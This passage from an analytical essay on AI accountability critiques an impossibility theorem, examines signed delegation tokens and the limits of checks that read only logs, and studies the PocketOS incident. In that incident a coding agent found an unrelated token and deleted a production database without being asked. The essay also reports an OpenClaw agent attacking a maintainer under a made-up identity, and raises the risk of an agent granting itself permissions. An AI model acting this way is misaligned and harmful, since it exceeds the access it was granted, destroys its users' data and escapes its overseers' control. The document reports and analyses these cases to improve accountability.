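The threshold rises with the size of the loop, so a firm could stay below it by adding participants. This reverses the usual worry about many hands, which is that adding participants makes accountability harder. A firm could also lower Λ by connecting Pryce to a simple calculator that takes her figures and returns a result. The calculator would form a mixed cycle with her and have an autonomy of 0, so Λ would fall to 0 for the whole group, even though nobody would understand the other two systems any better.

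A group with no mixed cycle is exempt at any level of autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of 20 officials and their staff who review everything that four AI systems produce. The systems receive no feedback within a round of decisions. Whether Pryce's group has a loop could therefore depend on how long a round lasts. If she changes the limits once a quarter, a model that covers a year has a loop, but a model that covers a single day does not.

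### A missing base rate

The second step of the proof rests on Tibebu and Shemtaga's Lemma 1. They argue that when an AI system's compound autonomy is 0.8, the other members of the loop have access to at most a fifth of the information about its behaviour. They infer that nobody in the loop can give the outcome a probability above 0.2.

That inference is mistaken because low mutual information means that Pryce's private knowledge barely improves her forecast, not that the outcome is improbable. Suppose the fund ends the day within 1% of its opening value on 90% of days, and each member's choices change that figure by at most one percentage point. Even if Pryce knows nothing about the systems' beliefs, she can put the probability at about 0.9. By the paper's own definition, that is how well she foresees the outcome, and it is more than four times the supposed maximum.

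The full proof in the appendix does not repair this. One part of it relies on the following inequality, where P is the overall probability of the outcome and I is the relevant mutual information:

foresight ≤ P + √(I / 2)

If P is 0.9 and I is 0, the inequality allows a foresight of 0.9. Tibebu and Shemtaga then state a bound that leaves out P.

Another claim in the appendix is that nobody can predict a system's actions with an accuracy above 1 minus its compound autonomy. This would be true only if every guess about the hidden part of its behaviour were wrong. If compound autonomy is 0.8 and the system is equally likely to buy or sell, a guess about the hidden part is right half the time, and the accuracy could be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is above the claimed limit of 0.2.

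The lemma also applies the same maximum to every member of the loop, including the AI systems. The justification given in the appendix is that each system must predict the others' responses. This does not explain the result for a loop of one person and one system, because the only autonomous AI behaviour the system has to predict is its own.

The proof has a gap, and its conclusion also seems to be false. Suppose there are only two types of outcome, the fund rising or falling, each with a probability of about 0.5 whatever the three members do. Each member could then bear a third of the responsibility for either outcome. Everyone's choices have a small effect, no share exceeds 0.5, the shares add up to 1, and each is large enough to matter. All four axioms therefore hold with a compound autonomy of 0.8, which the theorem rules out.

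Tibebu and Shemtaga defend their result against the objection that real AI systems may not fit the mixture assumption exactly. They calculate that a small departure from the assumption moves the threshold only slightly. If the departure is at most 0.05, for example, they would apply the theorem to a loop of three only when compound autonomy is above about 0.72, instead of 0.67. They also offer a version that replaces the mixture assumption with a measure of shared information. Neither reply restores the base rate, because both versions use the same reasoning from information to probability.

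### Rare harms need no autonomy

The Foreseeability Bound can leave accountability unassigned even when the AI systems have no autonomy. Suppose both of Pryce's systems do exactly what she would do, and there is a 2% chance that the market moves suddenly and the trust sells a bond at a very low price. She and the systems can each foresee that outcome with a probability of 0.02. Their shares of accountability can add up to at most 0.06, which leaves at least 0.94 unassigned.

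Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate allocation always exists below their threshold. Their proof gives each member a share in proportion to their foresight. If three members foresee an outcome with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their shares are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and nobody exceeds their limit. But this works only if the probabilities add up to at least 1. To show that they do, the proof relies on a legal principle about causation, but that principle cannot change the probability of a bad sale.

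The problem arises whenever there are three members and four or more possible types of outcome. Each member's probabilities across the types add up to 1, so the three members' probabilities total 3, and at least one type must receive a total below 1. The axioms then conflict at every level of autonomy, and the sharp boundary that gives the paper its title disappears.

Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the theory of proportional causation as one source for the Foreseeability Bound. That theory ties a defendant's liability to the probability that the defendant caused the harm, which is different from foresight as the theorem measures it. If a factory's carelessness raises the risk of a rare disease from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, there is a 75% chance that it caused any given case, but its foresight of that case was 0.0004.

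The theorem might be repairable if foresight meant how far an agent's private knowledge raises the probability of an outcome above its base rate. Low mutual information would then limit foresight. But Pryce would have almost no foresight of dangers that everybody already knew about, and a trustee should be especially ready to answer for those.

### Shares for software

Even if Lemma 1 were sound, the theorem would not give the right threshold for a human principal, because it allows AI systems to hold shares. Under Lemma 4, which follows from Lemma 1, the people in a loop can together bear at most 1 − Λ times the number of people. If Λ is 0.8, Pryce, the only human, could bear at most 0.2.

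Even below the threshold, she could not bear all the responsibility. One of the paper's invented examples is a hospital loop with a diagnostic model, a treatment recommender and a physician. Λ is 0.175, so Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that legitimate accountability is possible. But by their formula the physician can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility, and the other 0.175 must go to the two programs. A court can't fine a program or order it to repay a trust. If shares could go only to people, a sole human would fall short of full responsibility whenever Λ was above 0.

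The ownerless share also depends on excluding people outside the loop. According to the appendix, nobody outside the loop affects its outcome, because outsiders do not change the equations that describe its members. But an outsider's choice can be an input to those equations. In the hospital example, a third, resource-allocation program outside the loop sends its output to the treatment recommender, so it can affect what happens in the loop. Pryce's vendor could similarly affect her loop by updating the rebalancing system, and might then bear part of the responsibility.

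The model also holds the connections between people and systems fixed during the period it covers. Pryce's most important decision, to create those connections, came before that period. A column published by AIhub makes the related complaint that appeals to a system's "autonomous nature" draw attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to deploy it.

### Liability without shares

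The Foreseeability Bound and Completeness both conflict with ordinary legal practice. Suppose a delivery driver for the pharmacy chain carelessly injures a cyclist during his round. The chain is vicariously liable for the whole injury, even though no manager could have predicted the crash and the chain may have trained the driver well. Its liability comes from its relationship with the driver, so its foresight of the particular accident does not limit what it owes.

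Vicarious liability does not apply directly to software, because a program can't commit a tort. The doctrine can still make a firm liable for employees who use software carelessly, and it shows that a legal system can work without tying responsibility to foresight.

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the bound with Kant's principle that "ought implies can". The principle is a good reason not to condemn someone for an accident she couldn't foresee. It is a weaker reason to deny the cyclist compensation, and it does not excuse the chain from explaining how it trains its drivers.

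Completeness conflicts with joint and several liability. Suppose Pryce and the vendor are both careless and together cause the trust a single loss of $60,000. Where this rule applies, the children can recover the full $60,000 from either of them, but they can't collect it twice. If the vendor is bankrupt, Pryce pays everything. Each is liable for the whole loss, so if we treat their liabilities as shares, the shares add up to 2.

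Courts do sometimes use shares that add up to 1. If Pryce pays the $60,000, a court might let her recover 70% of it from the vendor. But this only divides the bill between the wrongdoers and does not reduce what either owes the children.

Tibebu and Shemtaga discuss joint liability in their reply to an obvious objection, which is that a system of accountability could leave part of the responsibility unassigned. If the shares need only add up to γ, the threshold becomes

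1 − γ/|C|

With γ at 0.6, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.67 to 0.8. The paper rejects this relaxation as a standard for good governance, partly because the law holds each joint defendant fully liable instead of accepting partial allocation. That describes joint liability fairly, but it is an argument against dividing responsibility into shares at all.

They also claim that the impossibility still holds, at a higher threshold, if the Foreseeability Bound applies to the group's combined foresight instead of each member's. The appendix does not derive that threshold. More promisingly, they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions, possibly with a version of the Shapley value, and leave the details to a later paper. They accept that the impossibility no longer holds if a collective causal contribution is enough for responsibility, as in some relational traditions such as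 Ubuntu ethics.

Accountability as answerability is even harder to divide. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how several disciplines use the term and, like Bovens, treats it as a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone entitled to receive it. Pryce can answer all of a court's questions about her conduct while the vendor answers all of the questions about its own, and the vendor's answers do not reduce how much she has to explain.

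Their review also casts doubt on the claim that the four axioms are the minimum that any legitimate accountability must satisfy. They cite a survey of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations' accountability, which found 113 different conceptions of accountability.

### What the simulations tested

Tibebu and Shemtaga report that computer experiments on 3,000 artificial groups confirmed all their predictions. For the main experiment, they generated random groups of five people and five AI systems and varied how densely the members were connected. The ownerless share was exactly 0 in every group below the threshold. Above the threshold, it was positive in every group with a mixed cycle, and the average for those groups rose from 0.11 in the sparsest networks to 0.28 in the densest.

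Tibebu and Shemtaga calculated that share with the formula 1 − |C| × (1 − Λ), counting negative results as 0. The formula gives a positive number exactly when Λ is above 1 − 1/|C|, so no random group could have contradicted the prediction. The experiment did not include forecasts by the members, which might have exposed the missing base rate. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that they tested only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real deployments.

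Another experiment used groups of three people and two AI systems with high average autonomy. Between 6.9% and 27.2% of the groups were above the threshold, depending on the minimum share that Non-Vacuity required. These percentages reflect the distribution from which the researchers drew the autonomy scores, so they don't measure how many real organisations have this problem.

Applying the theorem to a real organisation would also require precise measurements. In an invented example of ten traders and compliance staff working with eight trading systems, Λ is 0.621, just below the threshold of 0.667. If each autonomy score could be wrong by 0.05, the safety margin that Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend would lower the cutoff to about 0.567, and the group would count as ungovernable.

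Tibebu and Shemtaga call for estimates from deployed systems, but suitable evidence may be scarce. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) reports that none of the papers it reviewed studied agentic systems. It also warns that findings about chatbots, where a person can review every answer, do not apply to agents that act without review at each step.

The theorem also excludes some of the most worrying groups, because it assumes that feedback dies down until the loop settles into a single stable state. Two trading systems that react to each other's sales by selling more and more could fall outside the theorem.

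### A published response and a narrower claim

Blanchette accepts the theorem as proven and reports reaching the same result independently. He applies it to court cases on criminal risk scores, algorithmic discrimination and AI-assisted medical decisions, in which courts had to rule without being able to establish causation. He proposes giving nobody authority to act on a system's output where attribution has no adequate basis.

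That may be a sensible rule for some uses of AI, but the court cases do not support the theorem. A court that can't establish a cause lacks evidence, which better records could supply. Tibebu and Shemtaga's contradiction is supposed to remain even if everybody knows the complete causal model. If the axioms did prevent shares from adding up to 1, no record could change that.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, also argue that accountability is sometimes unachievable, but their argument is easier to defend. They identify 20 conditions that undermine accountability, drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They classify only three as conceptually impossible to overcome in every case, all concerning capacities that AI systems lack, such as the ability to experience punishment or feel remorse. They think people could in principle overcome the spread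 of responsibility across organisations, for example by changing liability rules.

Nguyen and colleagues apply their list of 20 conditions to OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains open-source software, after he rejected its proposed code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case. Shambaugh had no one to question, but the same would have been true if the agent had been following a simple script. He needed a reliable record of who was running it.

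## Signed delegation records and what a program can check

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to record who is running an AI agent. Shambaugh had no such record. The proposed digital credentials show whom an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Any service the agent contacts can check these credentials before doing what the agent asks.

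These credentials could also supply much of the evidence that a computable definition of accountability needs. However, they show only what a fiduciary permitted, and she can also be accountable for things she never permitted.

### Three linked tokens

The proposal extends two widely used standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one online service limited access to their account on another, such as letting a calendar read their flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who those people are, with an OpenID provider such as Google handling the login.

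A token is a piece of data that software presents to a service as proof of identity or permission. South and colleagues use three:

- *User ID token.* The OpenID provider signs this token, which identifies the human user.
- *Agent ID token.* This identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- *Delegation token.* The user signs this token, which refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

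The user creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changed a $200,000 limit to $2 million after Pryce signed the token, the check would fail.

Suppose Pryce and the trust's broker adopt this method:

1. Pryce logs in to an OpenID provider and registers her rebalancing system.
2. She signs a delegation token that lets the system trade in the trust's account until 30 June, with no trade above $200,000.
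3. The system sends the broker an order to sell $150,000 of bonds, along with the tokens.
4. The broker checks the signatures, the expiry date, the size of the order and whether Pryce has revoked the permission.
5. The broker sells the bonds and records which token authorised the sale.

The main benefit is that the broker now enforces the limit. Even if somebody tricks the system into ordering a $250,000 sale, the broker should refuse it.

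The signature shows only that somebody used Pryce's key. South and colleagues would allow a token to identify a person by an email account, which may be enough for booking a holiday. That identification would not show that Pryce is the trustee, so the broker would still need to see the trust deed.

### Whether revoking a permission stops the system

The authority condition requires the practical power to stop the system, so revocation matters more here than the signature. If Pryce revokes the token at 10 a.m., a broker that checks with the provider before every trade will refuse the next order. A broker that checks only the signature and expiry date could keep trading until 30 June. South and colleagues warn that a service that skips the full procedure loses some assurance that a token is still current.

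Frequent checks let the provider track which services the agent uses. An alternative standard, W3C Verifiable Credentials, lets an agent prove facts about itself without always relying on one provider, and reveal only the facts a service needs. But making revocation reliable takes more work under that standard.

Pryce could measure her power to stop the system by revoking a test token and timing how long the broker keeps accepting orders. The result would be better evidence than a contract stating that she may stop the system at any time.

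### Writing limits that software can enforce

South and colleagues distinguish between limits on tasks ("rebalance the portfolio") and limits on resources ("use only this account"). They recommend building on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them reliably. A user could write the limits in plain English, have a language model translate them into formal rules, and approve the result. They don't consider plain English instructions reliable enough on their own, and they acknowledge that users may overlook mistakes in the translation.

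Even a perfect translation keeps the flaws of the original instruction. Pryce's limit, for example, still doesn't cap the day's total. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that steps that were each authorised can add up to an effect that nobody approved. A daily limit of $400,000 would help, but someone has to keep the running total. If the trust used two brokers that each applied the limit separately, the system could sell $800,000 a day.

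Pryce could also require the system to ask her about unusual trades. This works only if it asks rarely, since people who receive many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the rebalancing system asks another company's agent to find a buyer for an obscure bond, and that agent asks a third to negotiate the price. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards published in April, reports that no production-ready standard lets every service in such a chain trace the authority back to the person who first granted it. OAuth is designed for cases where a person consents at the time and permission passes only once, from one client to one service. Developers who use it unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the person's own token or give it a permanent key with broad access. Neither practice leaves a good record of which agent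 acted and why it was entitled to.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension that would let services validate the whole delegation chain. South and colleagues suggest that each new agent translate the limits it receives into formal rules for its own systems. The user or the previous agent would then approve and log these rules. If an agent approved them, however, Pryce could have a complete record of decisions that no human had considered.

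### A human owner for every identity

Somebody also has to manage the tokens. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that AI agents, automated workflows and other machine identities outnumber human identities in businesses by more than 80 to 1. They claim that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm, and that organisations rarely assign accountability explicitly when agents delegate to one another.

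The obvious remedy is to require a named human owner for each machine identity, much as UK financial firms must name a senior manager for each part of the business. A program could then find every identity that has no owner or whose owner has left the company.

A company can easily meet this requirement in name only. At 80 machine identities per employee, a company with 500 employees has 40,000 of them. If it lists its head of security as the owner of them all, spending five minutes a year on each would take her more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A program should therefore also check that each owner can revoke access, has reviewed it recently and doesn't own more identities than one person could manage.

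Even a diligent owner may not be the accountable principal. An engineer at Pryce's investment firm might own the trading system's credentials and know exactly what they allow, but the firm is the party that owes the clients loyalty.

### A candidate definition

The three conditions for fiduciary accountability could become a computable definition along the following lines. It is an illustration, not an established legal or technical standard. A principal is accountable to a beneficiary for a system's action if the records satisfy all three tests:

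- *Authority.* An unbroken chain of signed grants leads from the principal to the system. At the time of the action, every grant was unexpired and unrevoked, and the action was within the limits of each.
- *Information.* Every report due to the principal in the seven days before the action reached her by its deadline.
- *Duty.* A register records an obligation from the principal to the beneficiary, which was in force at the time and covered the affected property.

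In symbols:

accountable = authority AND information AND duty

The definition needs a schedule of reports, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, offer a formula that could help to set one. They consider how far an AI system can proceed between checks before the risk of an error becomes too high. Let p be the lowest probability that a step is correct, given that all the earlier steps were correct. Let τ be the required probability that every step between two checks is correct. The greatest number of steps between checks is then

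L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If each trade has at least a 99% chance of being correct and Pryce wants at least a 90% chance that they all are, L* is 10. At ten trades a day, she needs a daily report. If each trade has a 99.9% chance, L* rises to 105, and a report every ten days would be enough. The formula assumes that someone corrects errors at each check, so an unread report would not count. Pryce would also need a trustworthy estimate of p, and a record of past trades can provide one only if someone has determined which were correct.

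### One trade of $150,000 and one of $250,000

Suppose Pryce's system sells $150,000 of bonds on 12 May. Her token is valid, all the daily reports arrived on time, and the register shows her duty as trustee to Nora and Theo. The program returns "accountable".

The next day, the system sells $250,000 of bonds through a second broker that doesn't check tokens. The sale exceeds the limit, so the authority test fails and the program returns "not accountable". This result is wrong because Pryce would escape accountability on the ground that her system exceeded its authority, a defence the common law denies her. She would also escape if she had switched off the daily reports, because the information test would fail.

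The error comes from treating permission for a particular action as a condition of accountability. The authority condition requires power over the system, and Pryce had that power whether or not she permitted the sale. The information condition also covers what she should have known. A better version would change two of the tests:

- *Authority.* The principal had the right to set and revoke the system's access, and the services it used would have applied her decision within five minutes.
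- *Information.* Every report reached the principal on time, or she was responsible for ensuring that it did.

The program would report separately whether the action was within the limits and whether any reports were missing.

| Action | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 sale, all reports delivered | Accountable | Accountable |
| $250,000 sale, all reports delivered | Not accountable | Accountable, and must explain why the sale exceeded the limit |
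| $150,000 sale, after Pryce switched off the reports | Not accountable | Accountable, and must explain the missing reports |

The revised results assume that the second broker would have stopped trading if Pryce had withdrawn the system's access. If the broker would have ignored the withdrawal, the authority test fails for that sale. The program would then have to separately assess her decision to connect the system to that broker, since she could still control the system at that point.

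For a sole trustee, the revised information test is very hard to fail, because nobody else is responsible for obtaining the reports. The test matters more for someone like the adviser with 10,000 accounts, whose firm may decide which reports she receives.

Pryce can be accountable for the $250,000 sale without having to pay for it. South and colleagues discuss the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by 49 US states. Under this law, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one doesn't follow it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. If the second broker had agreed to check Pryce's tokens and hadn't done so, the trust might have a claim to undo the sale. A court would first have to decide whether an oversized order counts as an error, since the system may have sent exactly the order it calculated.

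### What the logs leave open

Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, considers records necessary for accountability. He writes that designers can keep a computer system faithful to its goals either by guaranteeing in advance that it will follow a rule or by keeping records that let somebody audit it afterwards. He cites a 2008 paper on "information accountability" by Daniel Weitzner, Joan Feigenbaum and others. Pryce's limit is a rule that can be guaranteed in advance, and the broker's log allows a later audit.

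Kroll also notes that "correct" can mean either that a system follows its rules or that those rules are the right ones. The logs can show that the $150,000 sale followed Pryce's rules, but not that $200,000 was a prudent limit.

The Ariane 5 rocket, Kroll's opening example, shows how people can overlook a bad rule. The rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in 1996 because software tried to store a number that was too large for its format. The software helped to align the rocket on the ground and had no purpose after lift-off, but the designers had left it running in case of a brief launch delay. The inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed that decision. Programmers, testers and managers could each have exposed the problem, but each group concentrated on its own part. A signed record of every approval would have shown who accepted the design, but not whether they understood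 its consequences.

Similarly, a program can record that Pryce opened one of her reports at 8.05 a.m. and closed it four minutes later, but not whether she understood it. Planting errors in some of the reports, as the Lyon bank could do with its loan files, would provide evidence about her understanding that no analysis of the existing log could.

Loyalty is even harder to establish. Suppose Pryce chooses a broker because it charges the lowest fees. Now suppose she chooses the same broker and gives the same reason, but its owner has secretly promised her a job. The trading logs are identical in both cases. Li and colleagues prove that if two cases leave the same record but require different verdicts, no monitor that reads only that record can be right about both. Their result concerns whether an AI system still pursues its authorised goal, but the same reasoning applies to a trustee's motives.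 Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

Evidence from outside the log, such as Pryce's emails or the broker's testimony, could distinguish the two cases. Collecting more records in advance would also help, though it could not guarantee that a disloyal trustee would leave a trace. A program that finds no sign of disloyalty should therefore return "no conflict found" rather than "loyal".

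Cryptography can make the records more trustworthy. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Pryce's vendor could prove that the approved version of its model had produced a particular trade from approved data, while keeping the model secret. This would help if Pryce suspected that the vendor had replaced the version she tested, but it would not show that she had been right to approve that version. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave auditors to decide whether what a proof establishes satisfies the law.

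### The deletion of PocketOS's database

An incident at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, shows how much depends on which grants a program counts. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's main database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

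The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would allow this, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups appeared to be gone too.

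Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, reports that the company later recovered the data. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed this.

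#### Who granted what

Crane created the token to add and remove web domains. Neither he nor Railway claims that anyone gave it to the agent or asked the agent to delete anything. But the token also allowed volumes to be deleted, and it was a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Railway therefore treated the agent's command as it would have treated one from Crane.

The first version of the candidate definition could give either result on these facts, depending on what counts as a grant. If any valid token counts, the authority test passes, because the token covered the deletion. If the grant must name the agent, as a delegation token does, the test fails. The second reading describes what happened more accurately, but it would make PocketOS unaccountable for an agent it chose to run.

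Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane claims that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, and that Crane's had the broadest access possible, but he admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's records could show which options existed when Crane created the token, but whether the choice was clear enough is a matter of judgment. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises both companies, Railway for giving tokens so much power and PocketOS for apparently keeping one in its code.

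The credentials that South and colleagues propose might have prevented the deletion, since Railway could have refused the command from an agent without permission to delete. That would have worked only if Railway had stopped accepting the older kind of token. An agent that can search its user's files might also find the secret key that signs delegation tokens and use it to grant itself permission. *AI Identity* describes one defence, which is to store credentials in a separate vault and give agents only references to them.

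#### What Crane knew

Crane writes that he did not know the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had. He also complains that Railway "buried" in its documentation the fact that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A program could confirm that the documentation contained this statement, but it could not determine whether the founder of a small software company should have read it, or should have tested what the token could do before leaving it where an agent could find it.

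No report could have helped once the agent had sent the command. The revised authority test would also be too lenient here, because being able to revoke access within five minutes does little to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. In response, Railway now delays deletions requested by software for 48 hours so that users can undo them, as it already did for deletions made on its website. For actions like this, a definition should depend on whether the principal could have stopped or reversed the action before it did lasting harm.

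Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Railway's log of the command is much better evidence, but only of what the agent did.

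#### Whether anyone owed a fiduciary duty

The rental companies depended heavily on PocketOS, but dependence alone does not make a supplier a fiduciary. Crane describes the companies as paying subscribers. Unless PocketOS had undertaken to put their interests before its own, the duty test fails and the candidate definition returns "not accountable" under either version of the authority test.

PocketOS may still be contractually liable to its customers, and Railway to PocketOS. If a customer sued in California, PocketOS could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted autonomously, although Crane writes that it acted "entirely on its own initiative". As the head of the company, Crane may also owe fiduciary duties to PocketOS and its shareholders. Under Delaware law, a failure of oversight would breach those duties only if he had acted in bad faith, and nothing in his account suggests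 that he did.

The result would be different if Pryce had left a token with full access to the trust's account in a file on her computer, and a coding agent had used it to sell the children's bonds. She would not have authorised the sale or known about it in advance, but she would owe the children an explanation of why an agent could find that token.
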